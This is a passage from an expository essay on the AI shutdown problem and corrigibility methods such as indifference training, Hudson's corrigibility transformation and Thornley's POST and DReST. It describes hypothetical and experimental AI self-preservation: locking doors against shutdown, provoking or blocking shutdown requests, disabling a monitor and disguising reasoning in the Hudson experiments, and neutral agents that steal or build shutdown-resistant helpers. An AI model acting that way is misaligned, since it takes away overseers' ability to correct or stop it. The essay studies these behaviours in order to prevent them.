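A related proposal builds the fixed condition into an AI's training, which uses two kinds of simulation. One makes people try to stop the AI at some point, whatever it does, and rewards it if the button goes down and it shuts down as a result. The other keeps people from ever wanting to stop the AI and rewards it for its normal work. Training makes small changes to the AI that are calculated to raise its reward. Frightening or soothing people never changes whether they try to stop the AI in these simulations, so training doesn't encourage either.

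One critic imagined a case in which people see the AI doing something terrible and try to press the shutdown button. The AI locks the door to stop them. It reasons that they want to shut it down because of what they saw, not because a simulation made them want to, so the part of its goal about shutdown doesn't apply. The proposer replied that the training covers this case. The simulation lets the AI follow its plans, including any plan to lock the door, and then has people try to stop it. An AI that locks doors scores badly in that simulation, and it has no special way to tell an imposed wish from one with an ordinary cause.

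The critic next objected that the AI would have a reason to find out which kind of simulation it was in. It could do something alarming straight away and see whether anyone reached for the button. If nobody did, it was probably in the kind where nobody ever would, and it could get on with its work. So the training might reward alarming behaviour after all. The proposer admitted describing the set-up badly and suggested that people who don't try to stop the AI at first should sometimes try later, so that the AI would learn little from an early test. The critic thought an AI might then keep testing people and resist shutdown until it was sure.

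They also disagreed about what an AI would do once it left the simulations. In the real world, unlike in the simulations, people's wish to stop it depends on its behaviour. The critic argued that a capable AI would work this out from its general knowledge, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Evolution never selected for inventing contraception, but it produced people who could solve problems and liked sex, and they invented it. The proposer thought that a network could learn an exception for this one kind of influence, since the training data would contradict the general rule.

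The exchange ended without agreement. The proposer's argument is fairly convincing about what training rewards, but much less informative about what the trained AI will believe when it first operates outside training and its actions begin to affect the condition that training held fixed.

### Operators who know too little

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, it would make the AI neutral about whether the button is pressed, which isn't quite what its operators need. If the AI discovered a dangerous fault in itself, telling the operators would make them more likely to press the button. A neutral AI would have no reason to hide the fault, but no reason to report it either. Carey and Everitt likewise object that causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to inform people properly.

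Carey and Everitt propose three requirements. The AI must be *obedient*, shutting down whenever somebody asks. It must ensure that its user is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse for her. And it must be *cautious*, so that shutting it down never leaves her worse off on average than a neutral starting point. Without the last requirement, an AI could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that an AI meeting all three requirements benefits its user on average.

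So this AI has a reason to affect whether its condition is met. When a press is warranted, it should bring one about by giving the user the facts. The vigilance requirement still leaves room for some manipulation, as its proponents admit. An AI might cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant user would still prefer, on balance, to keep it running. The requirement also relies on someone being able to say what is good for the user, which the simpler methods were meant to avoid.

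### Rewarding an AI as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Hudson (2026) first gives the AI the power to refuse any update without penalty. An update is any change to the AI's goal, and a shutdown counts as one. Because the AI can refuse updates this way, it has no need to spend effort preventing requests for them, and the remaining task is to make it accept them.

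Take an AI that has to reach a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the AI finishes it, and only 4 on average if the AI accepts shutdown requests on the way, while the detour is worth 9. Hudson's method replaces the value of each action with the value it would have had if the AI refused all updates, and adds a small bonus, here 1, for accepting:

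| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 4 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the AI goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers only removed its power to refuse, it would make the detour. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

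The AI also has to be *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each action only for the reward attached to that action. The reward already includes the predicted future gains toward the original goal, so the AI can still plan ahead. But it doesn't care what it will be rewarded for tomorrow, so it has no reason to protect its goal until then. Because it receives the reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out, it gains nothing by tampering with the scoring.

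Hudson proves that a goal transformed in this way gives the AI no incentive to avoid updates, and that the AI performs as well as before until somebody requests one. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself for its own sake. The claim about performance also assumes that an action's results don't depend on the AI's goal, except that the AI sometimes keeps that goal. People might well treat an AI differently if they knew it accepted corrections, though Hudson expects this to work in the AI's favour.

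The first experiment used a small grid with two tiles that each shut the agent down 90% of the time. One tile belonged to a channel the designers had approved and the other didn't. The agent could disable either, but was supposed to disable only the unapproved one. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in two versions of the grid, about as often as the tile sent a request. Agents of every other design accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse disabled the approved channel in 63% and 80% of runs, as we would expect from the table above.

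In the second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to change their goal. Ordinary agents refused the request about 95% of the time. A large reward for having their goal changed worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but it also led agents to pass over ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit. Hudson wanted to avoid this incentive to cause the condition.

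In the third experiment, three language models had to cheat on impossible programming tasks while a monitor read their reasoning and threatened to shut them down. When the prompt offered a way to disable the monitor, they used it 73% of the time. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. But that prompt included the instruction to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it, so the fall may show little more than that the models follow instructions. Hudson didn't test a plain request to leave the monitor alone. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to almost none. This result is more interesting because the prompt included no instruction against disguising it, though most of the attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5. As a next step, Hudson suggests training models directly on such a goal.

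Some limits come from the method itself. An AI may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. The method also doesn't rule out an action that blocks requests without lowering the AI's score, so Hudson advises designers to make sure interfering with the channel always lowers the score at least a little. If the fastest route to the target happens to run through the cable that carries shutdown requests, the AI cuts the cable, because it scores the route as if it were going to refuse those requests.

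It also shares Bob's weakness. The AI does nothing to prepare for an update, because every action gets the value it would have if no update ever went through. It also doesn't avoid building helpers that resist updates, unless the designers can list the actions that create such helpers and attach a large penalty to each. Hudson gives a version with these penalties but leaves open how to write the list.

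The fire robot couldn't use the method, because a robot can't accept or refuse a fire. Hudson's AI can accept or refuse a request once it arrives, so the designers can ask what each action would be worth if the AI refused.

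## Leaving the two cases uncompared

Compensation and a fixed fire risk both apply to a robot that compares days with a fire to days without one, and both stop it from acting on the comparison. Under a different proposal, the robot never makes the comparison. It ranks a rescue above a blaze, and perhaps a quiet day above a false alarm, but has no preference between any day with a fire and any day without one. This is close to the manager's instruction, which left those pairs unranked.

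### Two ways to have no preference

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A over B, and has no preference between them if it would choose at random.

An agent with no preference between two options may be *indifferent* between them or have a *preferential gap*. The sweetening test distinguishes the two. If one option is improved slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer it, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference. An extra £100 a year probably won't decide the choice for someone torn between life as an accountant and life as a clown, though an extra million might.

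The robot whose fallback value equalled its chance of success was indifferent between a fire and a quiet day, so a slightly better pump gave it a reason to light fires. If the robot instead has a gap between the two, it prefers a rescue that also saves the petty cash to an ordinary rescue, but has no preference between either rescue and a quiet day. Indifference can't produce this pattern, because a robot that was indifferent between a quiet day and each rescue would also be indifferent between the two rescues.

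No single utility scale can represent such a robot's preferences. It needs one scale for days with a fire and another for days without, so a new pump can't make a rescue score higher than a quiet day. The gap in its preferences is also wider than the career-chooser's, because no improvement to a rescue, however large, makes the robot prefer it to a quiet day.

### Why shutdown needs a gap

The most developed version of this idea concerns AI shutdown. The first of three theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* describes an agent that can leave its button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's six conditions:

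- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind probability moving between prospects it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

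Such an agent reliably presses the button or prevents the press, depending on whether it prefers what it expects with the button pressed or unpressed.

The designers therefore need an agent with no preference between the two. If the agent's preferences are complete, they have no gaps, so it can lack a preference only by being indifferent. The second theorem shows how rarely this will happen. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. If it is indifferent between some short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short run. If it is instead indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run. So however many amounts a long run could earn, the agent can be indifferent between the long run and the short run for at most one of them. The third theorem concerns how much the agent will sacrifice to get the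 outcome it prefers.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) rejects completeness and proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer a long life with more money to a long life with less, but it has a preferential gap between every long life and every short one. Its trajectories form one group for each possible shutdown time, instead of the robot's two groups.

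Thorstad doubts that designers have to go this far. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that cared about people's wishes would care whether it had evaded a request to shut down, so the last of the six conditions would fail. The agent would also treat the request as evidence that continuing might be disastrous.

That is a fair description of a well-trained agent, but Thornley wants a safeguard for when training goes wrong. What counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by pleasing her isn't. POST is much simpler to state, and an agent could satisfy it even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

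### From a gap to a choice under uncertainty

A gap in the robot's preferences looks dangerous at first, because if the robot had to choose between a guaranteed rescue and a guaranteed quiet day, it would choose at random and sometimes light a fire. An AI with POST might likewise resist shutdown half the time.

Thornley replies that capable agents don't face such choices outside training. A competent agent gives every length at least a tiny probability whatever it does, because once a probability is zero, no later evidence can raise it. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore leave the same lengths possible and differ only in their odds. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips has these options:

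| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

Resisting uses resources that would have made one paperclip, but it makes a long life much more likely. An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist.

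Thornley's *neutrality* principle gives the opposite result. If two options leave the same lengths possible, and one is better given some length and at least as good given every other, a neutral agent chooses that one, however likely each length is. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns, so the agent allows it. Roughly, a neutral agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between lengths.

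Deriving neutrality from POST requires further assumptions, mainly that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Thornley and colleagues imagine an ice-cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour a customer gets. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. If she could have picked a flavour on Monday but happily spun the wheel instead, it would be odd for her to bribe him on Tuesday.

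They also need the gaps to extend from lives that are certain to lives that are uncertain. One seemingly natural rule, that the agent prefers whichever option is usually better and never worse when the lengths match, can produce circular preferences. They describe six options for which an agent following this rule prefers each option to the next and the last to the first.

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between two options when one is better given an early shutdown and the other is better given a late one, as happens with most investments. Thornley therefore derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+. Under this principle, the agent adds up an option's expected utility given each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely the option makes each time. The agent needs a way to weigh gains given an early shutdown against gains given a late one, which designers can set in training. It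 still doesn't need a preference between early and late shutdown.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't influence when shutdown happens. Designers who hold the probability of a press fixed want the same behaviour. Thornley's agent behaves this way because of its preferences, so it can have accurate beliefs about its influence over the button.

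### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce gaps, because an agent that can always tell what situation it is in has some best policy that involves no randomness. Thornley and colleagues get around this with DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and can't tell one round from another. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

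$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here *N* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this one, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the highest total it could have collected in a game of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has played two long games. In the third round, another long game multiplies its coins by 0.9, while a short game multiplies them by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so it does best to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as that length allows. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does both.

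Their main test used a grid in which the game ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 rounds. They scored *usefulness* as the share of the available coins that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. They scored *neutrality* by how evenly the agent chose between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split.

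The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. They scored 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality, and a 97–3 split would give about the same neutrality score. The DReST agents scored 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

Designers of a more capable agent may not know *m*, the best result possible at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving it out, with one coin worth 1 and another worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This threshold is fairly lenient, since an 89–11 split scores 0.5.

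These agents chose between lengths that were guaranteed, so the experiment showed that DReST can teach random choice but didn't test whether agents refuse to give something up for better odds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a range of grids and tested them on new ones. The DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents on the new grids, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that random choice helped to prevent overfitting. Neutrality on the new grids was about 0.75, well below the level in the simpler experiment.

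A fuller version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds experiments on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt offered a good and a bad option with early shutdown, and a good and a bad option with late shutdown. On new kinds of task after training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the two good options.

The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts with the same structure as the paperclip example. Paying to make a late shutdown more likely raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible shutdown time. None of the training prompts had involved this kind of uncertainty.

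| | Average probability of paying | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

This is evidence that training on certain outcomes carries over to uncertain ones. If the models had only become more random, the probabilities would have moved towards 50%, but they moved past it or away from it. However, a model that sampled its answers would still pay on about a quarter of these prompts, and a neutral agent would never pay.

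Further tests suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen still favoured influencing the shutdown time when doing so improved the score for every possible length, as a neutral agent should. Llama became reluctant to influence it even then, so it may have learned to avoid options that mention changing the shutdown time. In an earlier experiment, training reduced the rate at which a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%, which is roughly what random answering would produce. All of these models were choosing options in written scenarios, with no real shutdown to resist.

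### Trades that leave the agent worse off

Agents with gaps can end up worse off through a series of trades. Suppose an agent holds a ticket for a long run that earns $2. It is offered a short run in exchange and, having no preference, may accept. It is then offered a long run that earns $1 in exchange for the short run, and again it may accept. It has now traded a $2 long run for a $1 long run, which it ranks lower.

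Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. For instance, it could refuse any option it ranks below one it has already given up. Some philosophers call such plans irrational because they make a choice between two options depend on the past. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can follow a plan, and it clearly can.

An agent that plans ahead might also close its gaps even if no one exploits it. Suppose that half the time it must choose between a $3 short run and a $4 long run, and half the time between a $3 short run and a $1 long run. If it tosses a coin each time, half its runs are long, and these earn $4 or $1 equally often. If it instead takes the long run only when that earns $4, half its runs are still long, but they all earn $4. The agent ranks this result higher, but it now behaves as if it preferred a $4 long run to a $3 short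 run, and a $3 short run to a $1 long run, so its behaviour no longer shows a gap.

This is awkward because Thornley and colleagues rely on similar reasoning. They argue that training will discourage an agent from giving something up to change the odds, since it could have made the same change without giving anything up by randomising differently elsewhere. The same pressure would seem to discourage coin-tossing in the example.

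One reply is that DReST pushes the other way, because it gives less reward for repeating a length in the same game. Another is that, if Thornley is right that deployed agents never choose between certain lengths, an agent outside training has no random choices between them to improve. But this second reply conflicts with an assumption in the proof that giving something up to change the odds is wasteful, which is that the agent sometimes does face free choices of this kind. None of the experiments tested agents that could plan across many such choices, so it is still unclear whether gaps would last in a more capable planner.

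### The price of ignoring the odds

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform worse. In his example, a game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more and makes a second coin reachable. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, however valuable the second coin is, and still gets the maximum usefulness score, because its result is judged only against other games of the same length.

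Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

If Thornley is right about deployment, the coin-tossing happens only in training, but the comparison with taxes also applies to deployed agents. Thornley gives a very similar case. An agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can work for $1, with a 1% chance of being shut down right afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Working yields $100 on average, and stealing yields $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether or not shutdown follows.

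Thornley accepts this result. He argues that the thief doesn't resist shutdown, so people can retrain it to count theft as a loss and then try again. That is reasonable if its mistakes are small enough for people to survive.

### What a neutral agent may still do

Whatever the fire robot does, there is some chance of a fire and some chance of no fire, so a neutral version compares its options separately for days with a fire and days without one. If fetching the solvents takes time away from checking the tanks and cleaning the carpets, it makes both kinds of day slightly worse, so the robot leaves the solvents alone. If starting a fire makes neither kind of day worse, neutrality doesn't rule it out, and the robot may start one at random.

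Neutrality also permits the robot to light some fires that it has a reason to light. If it lights a fire in a metal bin that is easy to put out, it does better on days with a fire, as would a robot scored on the share of fires it puts out. Under Neutrality+, this gain can outweigh a small loss on quiet days.

Thornley discusses a parallel case in which an AI treats having resisted and survived as evidence of its power, so it expects more paperclips if it resists and shutdown comes late. He thinks such an AI would put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. He also thinks people can make resistance less worthwhile. The first point doesn't help in the manager's case, because lighting a bin already takes little effort.

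A neutral agent can also affect the condition by accident. Thornley's example is an AI that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is the most convenient. He recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. A neutral agent may also build helpers that resist shutdown, if they are useful enough however long the agent runs before shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide other helpers from people.

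A neutral agent won't use time or resources to make the condition either more or less likely. Reporting the frayed cable takes the robot a minute and only lowers the chance of fire, so a neutral robot doesn't report it. Similarly, an AI that is neutral about shutdown won't put any effort into repairing a broken shutdown button unless some other goal gives it a reason to.
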